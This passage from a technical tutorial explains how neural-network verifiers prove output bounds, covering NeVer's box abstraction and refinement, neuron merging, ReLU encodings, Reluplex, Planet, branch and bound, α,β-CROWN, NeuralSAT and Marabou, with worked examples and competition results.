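2. It replaces every sigmoid with boxes of width p.
3. It asks the HySAT solver for an input that drives the boxed model's output below l or above h. If HySAT answers UNSAT, the bound holds for the real network, and NeVer reports "safe".
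4. If HySAT answers SAT, it returns an interval for each input instead of a single number. NeVer takes the midpoint of each interval and runs the real network on the result. If the output is out of range, the counterexample is real, and NeVer reports "unsafe".
5. If the output is in range, NeVer treats the counterexample as spurious, divides p by r, and returns to step 2.

The loop resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a standard technique for verifying hardware and software. A CEGAR program uses each spurious counterexample to find which part of the model is too loose, then tightens that part. NeVer uses the counterexample only as a sign that some part is too loose, and narrows every neuron's boxes by the same factor. Pulina and Tacchella therefore called their refinement "triggered" by the counterexample rather than guided by it.

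### A worked example

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, whose pre-activations are x and 2x:

ν(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x)

Suppose the output must stay at or below 0.75. The real output rises steadily from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.581 at x = 1, so the bound holds. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses ordinary grid cells everywhere, with no special boxes for the tails.

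With p = 0.5, every box is 0.125 tall. At x = 1, the first neuron's box runs from 0.7311 to 0.8561, and the second neuron's box starts at 0.8808. The model's output is largest when the first activation is at the top of its box and the second is at the bottom:

2 × 0.8561 − 0.8808 ≈ 0.831

The model's largest output is 0.831, which is above the bound of 0.75, so HySAT returns SAT and might give x = 1 as a counterexample. The real network outputs 0.581 at that input, so the counterexample is spurious.

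With r = 2, the next width is 0.25 and the boxes are 0.0625 tall. The model's largest output is again at x = 1:

2 × 0.7936 − 0.8808 ≈ 0.706

This is below 0.75, so HySAT answers UNSAT and the bound is proved after two checks.

When a cell of width p begins exactly at x = 1, the model's largest output is 0.581 + p/2. A width of 1/3 is therefore enough to prove the bound 0.75, but proving 0.6 takes a width of about 0.037. Bounds closer to the real maximum require narrower cells.

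The spurious counterexample also contains information that NeVer does not use. At x = 1, the second pre-activation is 2, which is the left edge of its cell, so the bottom of its box equals the true activation. The first neuron causes the whole error of 0.25, because its activation can be 0.125 too high and counts twice in the output. A guided method could narrow the first neuron's boxes to 0.25 and leave the second neuron's at 0.5. The model's largest output would still fall to 0.706, which proves the bound with fewer boxes.

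Pulina and Tacchella used a much smaller refinement rate, r = 1.1. In this example, this rate produces widths of 0.5, 0.455, 0.413 and 0.376, and the model's largest output falls from 0.831 to 0.793, 0.759 and 0.729. The proof takes four checks instead of two, but the final boxes are wider.

Small steps can also loosen the approximation, because they move the edges of the cells. A smaller p is guaranteed to give a tighter approximation only when the old width is a whole multiple of the new one, although Pulina and Tacchella state that it always does. Dividing p by 1.1 again brings it to 0.342 and the model's largest output to 0.703, but dividing once more brings p to 0.310 and raises the largest output to 0.724. An UNSAT answer is still a valid proof at any width, but a refinement step may fail to remove the counterexample that triggered it.

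### What the midpoint test can miss

NeVer tests only one point of the input box that HySAT returns. Suppose the output in the example had to stay at or below 0.575, and HySAT returned the interval from 0.9 to 1. The midpoint, 0.95, gives an output of 0.572, which is within the bound, so NeVer would treat the counterexample as spurious. But the interval also contains x = 1, where the output, 0.581, exceeds the bound.

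This mistake cannot produce a false "safe" result, because the narrower boxes still include the real violation and HySAT will keep returning SAT. But it delays the correct answer, possibly forever. However narrow the boxes are, the model allows some outputs above the limit for inputs whose real outputs are just below it, and HySAT may keep returning those inputs.

A short search from the midpoint would help in this example, because increasing x from 0.95 soon reaches a real violation. Many current verifiers run such a search, called an adversarial attack, before attempting a proof.

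### The robot-arm study

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on their three-neuron robot-arm network, which predicts one coordinate of the hand of a PUMA 500 industrial robot from the angles of its six joints. A simulator supplied 141 training examples, all with that coordinate between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range they considered safe. That is few for six inputs, since a grid with only three values per joint would have 729 points.

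The network nevertheless looked accurate. The researchers left out each example in turn, trained on the other 140, and measured the error on the one left out. The root-mean-square error was 2.4 centimetres and the largest error was 12.3 centimetres.

They then looked for the tightest output bound NeVer could prove. They began with the desired range of ±0.35 metres, widened it whenever NeVer found a real counterexample, and tried to narrow it again after a proof. Every run started at p = 0.5.

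| Required range (metres) | Result | Checks | Total time (seconds) | Time in HySAT (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | Unsafe | 8 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| ±0.450 | Unsafe | 9 | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| ±0.550 | Unsafe | 12 | 6.87 | 5.66 |
| ±0.575 | Safe | 11 | 6.16 | 4.99 |
| ±0.600 | Safe | 1 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| ±0.650 | Safe | 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The tightest proved range, ±0.575 metres, is about 64% wider than the safe range. Most of the excess comes from the network rather than the boxes. NeVer found a real input that pushes the output beyond ±0.55 metres, so even a perfect verifier could not have proved a range that narrow. The network's output can therefore fall more than 20 centimetres outside the safe range, although its largest error in the accuracy test was 12.3 centimetres.

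The two ranges closest to the network's real limit took the most checks. NeVer had to reduce p from 0.5 to about 0.19 to prove the ±0.575 range. It proved the two widest ranges on the first attempt, and training the network took most of the time in those runs.

The midpoint test can miss large violations. In the run for ±0.35, the first seven midpoints all gave outputs within the range, although the network exceeds it by a wide margin for some inputs. A direct search for large outputs might have found a violation sooner.

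### The price of narrower boxes

Starting with narrow boxes is not better, even though NeVer may otherwise need many rounds to reach a suitable width. Pulina and Tacchella checked the ±0.65 range at p = 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 and got the same answer each time, but the running time rose from 0.13 seconds at the widest setting to 27 hours at the narrowest. The number of clauses in the solver's query rose from 2,501 to 29,322 and then to 443,400. The first tenfold reduction in width made the solver more than 200 times slower, and the second made it more than 3,000 times slower still. Even the run at p = 0.05 took longer than the 14 seconds of solver time needed for all 42 checks in the robot-arm study.

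Pulina and Tacchella measured checking time on only one query and one small network, but their advice to start with wide boxes should hold whenever checking time rises this steeply as the boxes narrow. A failed check with wide boxes wastes little time, but needlessly narrow boxes can add hours. With a large r, the boxes become narrow enough in fewer checks, but the last check may be slow because its boxes are much narrower than the proof needs.

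### Merging neurons to make the network smaller

Narrowing the boxes makes each neuron's model more precise, but the query still contains every neuron. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) instead checked a smaller network, made by merging neurons in a ReLU network. They required the smaller network's output to be at least as large as the original's for every allowed input, so if the smaller network never exceeds h, the original doesn't either.

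Merging arbitrary neurons would not guarantee this, so the method first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies and divides its outgoing connections among them. Each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign, and increasing its value always pushes the network's output in the same direction. Splitting the neurons doesn't change what the network computes.

The method can then merge copies of the same type within a layer. If increasing the copies' values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, and if increasing them lowers the output, it takes the smaller. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the copies' outgoing weights.

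Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give a small example. The input x lies between 20 and 21, and two ReLU neurons compute 10x and x. Their outgoing weights are 3 and 4, so the output is

3 × 10x + 4 × x = 34x

which is at most 714. The merged neuron computes 10x and has an outgoing weight of 7, so the smaller network outputs 70x, which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470. Suppose the output must not exceed 800. The solver may return x = 20, where the smaller network outputs 1,400 but the original outputs only 680. The only possible refinement is to undo the merge, which restores the original network. The whole process then takes longer than checking the original directly.

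In a larger network, Elboher and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to separate. They run both networks on it and find the difference between each original neuron's value and that of the merged neuron that represents it. They multiply this difference by the change that merging made to an incoming weight, and separate the neuron with the largest product.

This loop always ends if each solver call does, because there are only finitely many merges to undo. In the worst case, it finishes by checking the original network. NeVer can keep dividing p, so its loop has no such end point.

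Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They used Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks, and gave it up to 20 hours per query. Of 90 queries, Marabou finished 58 with merging and 35 without it.

Another 900 queries tested whether small input changes could alter the network's advice. Merging reduced the median time from 15.07 to 0.026 seconds on the queries that both versions finished. But the version with merging finished only 805 queries, compared with 893 for Marabou alone. Merging saves a great deal of time if a small network is enough for the proof, but repeated refinement can take up the time saved.

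Two later methods reduce the number of refinements. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) also allows a neuron to be replaced by a constant, its highest or lowest possible value, when this loses less precision than merging. After a spurious counterexample, the method keeps refining until the approximation no longer violates the bound at that input before calling the solver again. Their tool was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the earlier merging method.

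Cohen and colleagues adjust the bound as well as the network. In their example, the smaller network outputs at least 1,400 and the original at most 714, so merging adds at least 686 to every output. Proving that the smaller network stays at or below 1,486 therefore proves that the original stays at or below 800. The smaller network's largest output is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement. In their experiments, this method finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for merging alone. It did worse on one of the three digit-recognition networks, finishing 529 queries while merging alone finished 595.

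Researchers still merge neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes an implementation in the verifier CORA that merges those with similar ranges.

### NeVer2 and refinement of individual neurons

NeVer's successor, NeVer2, refines individual neurons instead of narrowing every box. An early prototype, described in *NeVer 2.0* (2020), relied on other groups' verifiers. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella then presented their own verification engine in *pyNeVer*, with a separate precision setting for each neuron. When a ReLU neuron's pre-activation could be positive or negative, the coarse setting covers both cases with one approximation, while the precise setting handles each case separately.

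The test used nine ACAS Xu queries that the engine could not prove with every neuron on the coarse setting. With every neuron on the precise setting, the engine proved all nine in a total of 1,422 seconds. With at most one precise neuron per layer, it proved seven, and all nine runs took a total of 148 seconds.

Precision in a few well-chosen places can therefore be enough, but the verifier has to find them. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether a spurious counterexample could help it do so. Their method picks an out-of-range output of the model and searches at random for an input that makes the real network's output close to it. It then scores each neuron by its relevance to the real network's output at that input and by the area of its approximation, which measures how loose the approximation is.

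The comparison used the same nine queries and made six neurons precise in every run. An updated version of the unguided method, which chooses neurons by approximation area alone, proved all nine. The guided method involves random choices, so two versions of it each ran ten times on every query. One succeeded in only 58 of its 90 runs and the other in only 55.

Demarchi and Guidotti think the unguided method did better because it chooses a neuron in each layer after computing the effect of its choices in earlier layers. The guided versions make all their choices in advance. They also refine only once, so the experiment does not show how well guidance would work in a full refinement loop.

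The current NeVer2, a tool for designing, training and verifying networks (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024, *NeVer2*), does not appear to use this guidance. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it chooses the next neuron by its position in the network or by its approximation area. The counterexample therefore triggers refinement but does not guide it, as in 2010. NeVerTools' *Command-line interface* lists verification support only for ReLU networks, so NeVer2 also no longer verifies the kind of network NeVer was built for.

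### Guidance in a leading verifier

α,β-CROWN, which took first place in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, also alternates between approximation and refinement. It computes bounds on the output, and if they are too loose, it splits the problem into two parts and bounds each part separately. For ReLU networks, it can do this by choosing a neuron and treating its positive and negative cases separately. A good choice can save thousands of later splits.

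In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) use the spurious counterexample to guide this choice. They argue that a neuron with a wide range is not necessarily the one causing the spurious counterexample. In their example, one neuron's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, the approximation overestimates the first neuron's activation by 1 and the second's by 2. If both neurons affect the output equally, the verifier should split the second, even though its range is narrower.

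Finding the counterexample takes almost no computation. The verifier has already bounded the output from below with a linear function of the inputs, and the signs of the coefficients determine where that function is smallest. Li and colleagues then score each neuron by multiplying its influence on the bound by the error in its approximation at that point. They count only errors that the verifier cannot reduce by adjusting its bounds.

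They compared this rule with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound. On a deep image-classification network, guidance reduced the average number of branches explored from 1,699 to 8. The average time fell only from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds, because most queries needed almost no splitting under either rule. On a wide network, guidance was faster on most queries but much worse on a few, and the average number of branches rose from 33,533 to 52,884.

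Li and colleagues also measured how much the counterexample contributed by calculating the errors at the centre of the input region instead. The average number of branches rose only slightly on the deep network, from 8 to 11, but on the wide network it rose from 52,884 to 79,847, so the counterexample was a better guide there than the centre. BaBSR, which doesn't use a counterexample, still needed fewer branches on average on the wide network.

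## Encoding ReLU neurons and searching their cases

A ReLU neuron's activation function consists of two straight pieces, so linear constraints can represent it exactly, whereas they can only bound a sigmoid's curve. If the neuron's pre-activation y is positive, the neuron is active and its activation z equals y. If y is negative, the neuron is inactive and z is 0. Once a solver fixes the case for every neuron, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs, and linear programming can decide whether the output breaks the bound.

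Exact methods are guaranteed to finish on ReLU networks, which is not true of sigmoid networks. A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of cases, and each gives a problem that known algorithms always solve, even if the largest output exactly equals h. The number of combinations still makes verification difficult, and the problem is NP-complete. Even so, switching to ReLUs helped a great deal in practice. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) observed in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that attempts to verify sigmoid networks had proved far less scalable than work on ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions.

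### Writing a ReLU as constraints

The most direct encoding joins the two cases with an "or":

(y ≥ 0 and z = y) or (y ≤ 0 and z = 0)

Both cases allow y = 0, which does no harm because they agree that z is 0 there. In SMT-LIB, an if-then-else expression states the same condition in one line:

`(assert (= z (ite (>= y 0) y 0)))`

Unlike the exponential, this expression belongs to the standard language, so any SMT solver for linear arithmetic can read it.

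Mixed-integer programming offers another encoding. It handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it replaces the "or" with a variable δ that is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If the pre-activation lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ y
- z ≤ u · δ
- z ≤ y − l · (1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the last line becomes z ≤ y, which together with z ≥ y gives z = y. With δ = 0, the third line becomes z ≤ 0, so z is 0 and y cannot be positive. Bunel and colleagues, who credit this form to Tjeng and Tedrake, compute l and u by passing the input intervals through the network one layer at a time.

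The values of l and u affect the speed of the search as well as its correctness. A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this looser problem has no solution, the solver can return UNSAT without trying any cases. For a neuron with y between −1 and 3, the looser constraints allow z to reach 0.75 at y = 0, where the true activation is 0. An engineer who doesn't know the range can replace u and −l with a very large constant M. The encoding remains correct, but with M = 1,000 the looser constraints let z reach 500 at y = 0, so they rule out almost nothing.

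### One linear program for each combination

A solver could try every combination of cases and solve a linear program for each. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons in each network of the ACAS Xu aircraft system.

Many of these combinations are impossible. For example, if one neuron computes x and another computes −x, they can't both have positive pre-activations. But a general-purpose solver has to find such conflicts during the search. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested four SMT solvers on eight simple queries about the aircraft networks, using the if-then-else encoding. With a limit of four hours per query, two solvers answered two queries each and the other two answered none. The optimiser Gurobi, using the large-constant encoding, answered three within about a second each but timed out on the others. According to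 its logs, it was fast when it needed no case splits and ran out of time when it did.

### How Reluplex postpones the choice

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm delays choosing a case for as long as it can. It represents each neuron by two variables, y before the ReLU and z after it, and temporarily allows them to violate z = max(0, y). The weights connect each y to the previous layer and each z to the next, so the ReLU relation between y and z is the only nonlinear part of the query.

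The algorithm extends simplex, the standard method for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, starting at 0, and a set of equations that always hold. Each equation defines one basic variable in terms of several non-basic ones. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly and then use the equations to update the basic variables. To change a basic variable directly, the solver must first pivot, rearranging an equation so that the variable trades places with a non-basic one.

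Reluplex repeats these steps:

1. If a variable is outside its limits, bring it back inside, pivoting first if necessary.
2. If every variable is within its limits but some pair violates z = max(0, y), change y or z so that the pair agrees. This may push other variables outside their limits, which returns the solver to step 1.
3. If the same pair has needed five such repairs, split on it. One branch adds y ≥ 0 and the other adds y ≤ 0.

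The solver returns SAT when every variable is within its limits and each ReLU's input and output variables satisfy the ReLU function. A branch fails when a basic variable is outside its limits and no non-basic variable has room to change in the direction that would bring it back. If every branch fails, the solver returns UNSAT.

Katz and colleagues chose the threshold of five by experiment. Some threshold is necessary because two repairs can keep undoing each other. With a threshold, the search always ends, provided that the simplex steps follow a rule that prevents cycling. In the worst case, the solver splits on every neuron and is back to solving one linear program per combination of cases.

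### An example solved without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a network that has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and an output v:

- y₁ = x
- y₂ = −x
- v = z₁ + z₂

Their printed equations give an output of |x|, the absolute value of the input, although they state that the output always equals the input. The difference does not affect the example, which considers only inputs between 0 and 1. The query is whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1.

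Reluplex adds three variables that measure the error in each equation and must therefore equal 0:

- a₁ = y₁ − x
- a₂ = y₂ + x
- a₃ = v − z₁ − z₂

At the start, every variable is 0, and the only problem is that v is too small.

| Step | x | y₁ | z₁ | y₂ | z₂ | v | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Raise v to its lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
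| 2. Return a₃ to 0 by raising z₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Raise y₁ to agree with z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Return a₁ to 0 by raising x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Return a₂ to 0 by lowering y₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 2, every variable is within its limits, but the first pair violates its ReLU constraint because z₁ is 0.5 and y₁ is 0. Step 3 repairs the pair but breaks the first equation, and the last two steps restore the equations. The second pair then needs no repair, since the ReLU of −0.5 is 0. The solver returns SAT with x = 0.5 without splitting on either neuron.

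In step 2, the solver happened to raise z₁. If it had raised z₂ instead, it would then have raised y₂ to 0.5 to make the second pair agree, which would have made a₂ too large. Lowering x would correct a₂, but x is already at its lower limit, so the solver would have to set y₂ back to 0, and the pair would disagree again. It could repeat these moves until it reached the threshold and split. If the second neuron is active, x must be 0 and the output can't reach 0.5. If the neuron is inactive, z₂ is 0, so the solver must raise z₁, which leads to the solution in the table.

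### Tightening limits and undoing splits

Reluplex also uses the equations to narrow the limits on each variable. If y = 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, then y must lie between 1 and 4. A neuron with this pre-activation is always active, so the solver can replace its ReLU with z = y and never split on it. In the example above, the limits on x put y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between −1 and 0, so the first neuron is fixed as active and the second as inactive before the search begins.

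Tightening is more effective after a split. Suppose x can range from −1 to 1 in the same network, and the output must not exceed 1.2. Both neurons are now undecided. If the solver assumes that the first is active, then x is at least 0, so the second must be inactive and the output equals x, which is at most 1. If the solver assumes that the first is inactive, the same argument applies with the neurons exchanged. Because one split determines the state of both neurons, the solver proves the bound with two cases instead of four.

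On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. For a network with 300 ReLUs, 30 splits produce at most about a billion combinations, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for splitting on all 300. Many branches also end before all 30 splits are made.

Simplex programs often tighten limits sparingly because doing so takes time. Reluplex tightens them after every pivot for the variable that has just become basic, and for all the equations once every few thousand pivots. This saves more time than it takes, because eliminating a ReLU can halve the remaining search.

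If tightening raises a variable's lower limit above its upper limit, the current branch has no solution. Reluplex then traces the contradiction to the splits responsible, as a SAT engine does with its guesses. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, so the solver can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once, which is called back-jumping.

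Reluplex can also simplify its search for a violation by discarding some possible inputs. If a pre-activation ranges from −0.0001 to 5, the solver may raise the lower limit to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, because a counterexample may lie among the discarded inputs. With an over-approximation, by contrast, UNSAT is reliable and SAT is not.

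### Planet's relaxation and SAT search

While Reluplex repairs individual pairs, it has little information about what the rest of the network allows. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, took a different approach in a tool named Planet, which starts with a linear over-approximation of the whole network. For an undecided neuron with y between l and u, it uses three constraints:

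- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ y
- z ≤ u · (y − l) / (u − l)

These linear constraints enclose a triangle whose lower edges are the ReLU itself and whose upper edge joins its two end points. No tighter linear constraints exist for a single neuron. Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 in the mixed-integer encoding gives exactly the same constraints. According to Bunel and colleagues, Reluplex uses the weaker upper limit z ≤ u. If y ranges from −1 to 3, this limit allows z to reach 3 at y = 0, while the triangle allows only 0.75.

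In the network that computes |x|, with x between −1 and 1, the triangles give z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and z₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. The output, z₁ + z₂, is therefore at most 1, so Planet can prove the bound of 1.2 without any splits. The weaker limits allow each activation to reach 1 and the output to reach 2, so the earlier proof needed a split.

Planet first computes l and u with interval arithmetic, then improves them by using linear programming to find the smallest and largest possible value of each neuron. The linear programs include the condition that the output breaks the bound, so the ranges need to cover only inputs that might be counterexamples. Narrower ranges make the triangles smaller, which can narrow the ranges further, so Planet repeats the process until the improvements become small.

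A SAT engine then searches the cases. It has a true-or-false variable for each case of each neuron, and the search proceeds as follows:

1. The SAT engine derives whatever follows from the cases it has already chosen and the clauses it has learned.
2. Planet passes the neurons' ranges forwards and backwards through the network to see whether the chosen cases settle any other neurons. This is much faster than solving a linear program.
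3. A linear program checks whether the output can still break the bound, using exact equations for the decided neurons and triangles for the others.
4. If the program has no solution, the SAT engine learns a clause that rules out this combination. If it has one, the engine chooses a case for another neuron and continues.

When every neuron has a case, no triangles remain. A solution at that point is a real counterexample.

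Short clauses are more useful than long ones because they rule out more combinations of cases. A clause with the cases of three neurons rules out an eighth of all combinations, while one with thirty rules out only about a billionth. Planet therefore tries to include only the cases that caused the contradiction. It allows each chosen case to be violated by some amount and uses the linear programming solver to keep the total violation small. It then makes the most-violated case strict and solves again. When the strict cases alone have no solution, Planet stops and builds the clause from only those cases.

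Planet also derives clauses from linear programs that have a solution. It minimizes the sum of the undecided neurons' activations. If the minimum is above 0, those neurons can't all be inactive, so the SAT engine adds a clause that requires at least one of them to be active whenever the cases chosen so far hold.

Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. On their own, Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow to be practical. Adding Planet's linear constraints to the queries made Yices faster, though still slower than Planet, and made Gurobi slightly faster than Planet in most cases. The relaxation therefore appears to have contributed more than the specialised search. The result also suggests that Gurobi's poor performance in the Reluplex comparison was partly due to the loose encoding, although the two experiments used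 different networks.

Planet could still slow down sharply when the input range widened. On a digit-recognition network, it took less than two minutes to prove that changing pixels by up to 8% could not make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4. When Ehlers raised the limit to 12%, Planet found no answer in four hours. A wider input range leaves more neurons undecided and makes their triangles larger, and the clauses Planet learned in the 12% run were long.

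### Branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, a general optimisation method. α,β-CROWN also uses branch and bound, alternating between bounding the output and splitting the problem into parts. The search discards each part that the bounds prove safe, and it ends when no parts remain or it finds a real counterexample.

This description separates three choices that the earlier algorithms had combined: how to compute the bounds, where to split, and which part to examine next. Bunel and colleagues could then change one without changing the others.

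Planet keeps the same triangles throughout the search, even though splitting on one neuron also narrows the ranges of others. If a range shrinks from [−1, 3] to [−1, 1], rebuilding the triangle lowers its height at y = 0 from 0.75 to 0.5. Bunel and colleagues tested a version that split on ReLUs as Planet does but recomputed all the ranges and triangles after every split. It averaged 1.7 seconds per part, over a thousand times as long as Planet. It still performed significantly better than Planet on the deep aircraft networks, because it had far fewer parts to examine. On the shallow collision network it was much slower than Planet, which suggests that the extra precision matters most when errors can build up over many layers.

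Splitting the input box is an alternative to splitting on neurons. This alone made little difference in tests, but it allowed a quick estimate of how much each possible split would improve the bounds. Choosing the best split reduced the number of parts about tenfold.

The order in which a verifier examines the parts matters only if a counterexample exists, since a proof has to cover every part. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts with the parts that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It judges likelihood by how far the approximate output breaks the bound and by how many splits have already tightened the approximation. In tests on 690 queries, the method was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers on digit images and up to 80 times faster on small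 colour photographs. As expected, it helped most on queries where the bound was false.

### Replacing linear programs with fast bounds

Linear programming becomes slow on large networks. Ehlers had to simplify a standard digit-recognition network because finding the lower limit of a single neuron in the original took more than 30 minutes, and Planet needs two limits for every neuron.

Linear bound propagation, the technique behind the leading current verifiers, avoids solving these programs. It places one straight line above each undecided ReLU and one below it, then substitutes the lines into the formula for the output, working backwards from the last layer. Where an activation has a positive weight, an upper limit on the output uses the upper line, and where the weight is negative, it uses the lower line. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose largest value over the box is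 easy to find. For the |x| network with x between −1 and 1, substitution gives

v ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This is the same limit that linear programming gives, but computing it takes only a few multiplications and additions. For a large network, these become matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform quickly.

The upper line is always the top edge of the triangle, but there are many possible lower lines. Any line z ≥ αy with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. In the same network, the lower limit on the output is

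v ≥ α₁x − α₂x

If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −1. If the two slopes are equal, the smallest value is 0, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, gradually changing them in whatever direction improves the limit. The α in its name refers to these slopes.

The β refers to how the verifier accounts for splits. Suppose the output is at least x, the box runs from −1 to 1, and the current branch assumes x ≥ 0. Minimising x over the box ignores that assumption and gives −1. But in this branch, subtracting βx from the output cannot raise it if β ≥ 0, so the minimum of x − βx over the whole box is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, that bound is 0. The verifier can therefore include the split without a linear programming solver, and it adjusts β in the same way as the slopes.

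α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are linear conditions that link several neurons, such as δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 for two neurons that can't both be active. For smaller networks, it uses its limits in the mixed-integer encoding and passes the query to an optimiser. The encoding thus remains useful when tight values of l and u are available.

Other successful tools use similar methods. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, vibecheck placed second. Stony Brook University researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several ways of bounding the output with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor. PyRAT, which placed third, represents possible neuron values as sets called zonotopes and splits either the inputs or the ReLUs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, still placed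 ninth of 13 by searching for a counterexample and then computing bounds without splitting.

### Learning from conflicting cases

Branch and bound can repeat work. If neurons 3 and 7 can't both be active in any counterexample, a verifier may prove this again in thousands of branches that differ only in the cases of other neurons. A learned clause that rules out both being active avoids the repetition, as in other SMT problems.

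NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, combines conflict-driven clause learning with a theory solver that over-approximates the network. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a design much closer to Planet's. It uses exact equations for decided neurons, the same triangles as Planet for undecided ones, and clauses learned from conflicts.

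Finding a short clause can be slow if the verifier has to solve several linear programs, as Planet does. *PICID* (2025) instead derives the clause from the proof that a branch has no solution. When linear constraints conflict, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. The clause can leave out any case that contributes nothing to the proof.

Clauses from one query can also help in later ones. To find how much an image can change before a network misclassifies it, an engineer runs many queries that differ only in the size of the input box. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the clauses and reuse them across queries. This is safe if the new query's input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie within the old ones, because a combination that is impossible in a larger region is also impossible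 in a smaller one. The solver can't reuse clauses from a smaller box in a larger one.

Before exploring a branch further, their verifier uses a SAT solver to check whether the current cases contradict a saved clause or determine the case of any other neuron. Across three kinds of task, this made verification up to 1.9 times faster. The gain is modest compared with those from better bounds, but the method can be added to any branch-and-bound verifier.

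### What Marabou keeps from Reluplex

Elsaleh and colleagues built their method into Marabou, which began as a new implementation of Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the solver still has its own simplex engine, lets ReLU pairs violate the ReLU constraint during the search, and splits cases only when necessary. However, it no longer repairs the pairs one at a time by default.

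Its replacement, DeepSoI, measures how far all the pairs are from agreeing. Because z is at least 0 and at least y, a pair agrees exactly when either z or z − y is 0. DeepSoI picks one of these two quantities for each neuron and uses a linear programming solver to minimize the sum of the chosen quantities. If the sum reaches 0, every pair agrees and the solver has found a counterexample. Otherwise, DeepSoI changes some of its choices, partly at random, and tries again.

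In the example that Reluplex solved in five steps, DeepSoI might start by treating both neurons as inactive and minimising z₁ + z₂, which equals the output and so can't fall below 0.5. If it then treats the first neuron as active, it minimises (z₁ − y₁) + z₂, which reaches 0 at x = 0.5. When the search fails, Marabou uses the record of which neurons most affected the sum to help choose where to split.

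*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) compared DeepSoI with Marabou's version of Reluplex on 990 queries about image-recognition and aircraft-taxiing networks. DeepSoI solved 730 and Reluplex solved 263. Each of the eleven networks had 90 queries. On three of them, Reluplex solved none, while DeepSoI solved between 42 and 87 per network.

Marabou has also adopted linear bound propagation, which it runs each time it reaches a new point in the search. Splits now take less computation too. Marabou gives z − y a variable of its own at the start, so it can make a neuron active by lowering that variable's upper limit to 0, or inactive by doing the same to z. This avoids adding equations during the search, which would force simplex to recompute all the others. The change more than halved the simplex engine's running time in the developers' measurements.

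These changes kept Marabou competitive for several years. It came second overall in the 2023 competition, with the highest score of any verifier that ran without a graphics processor. It was not among the 13 tools entered in 2026, when tools running on machines with graphics processors took the first eight places.

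## How large a network the solvers can handle

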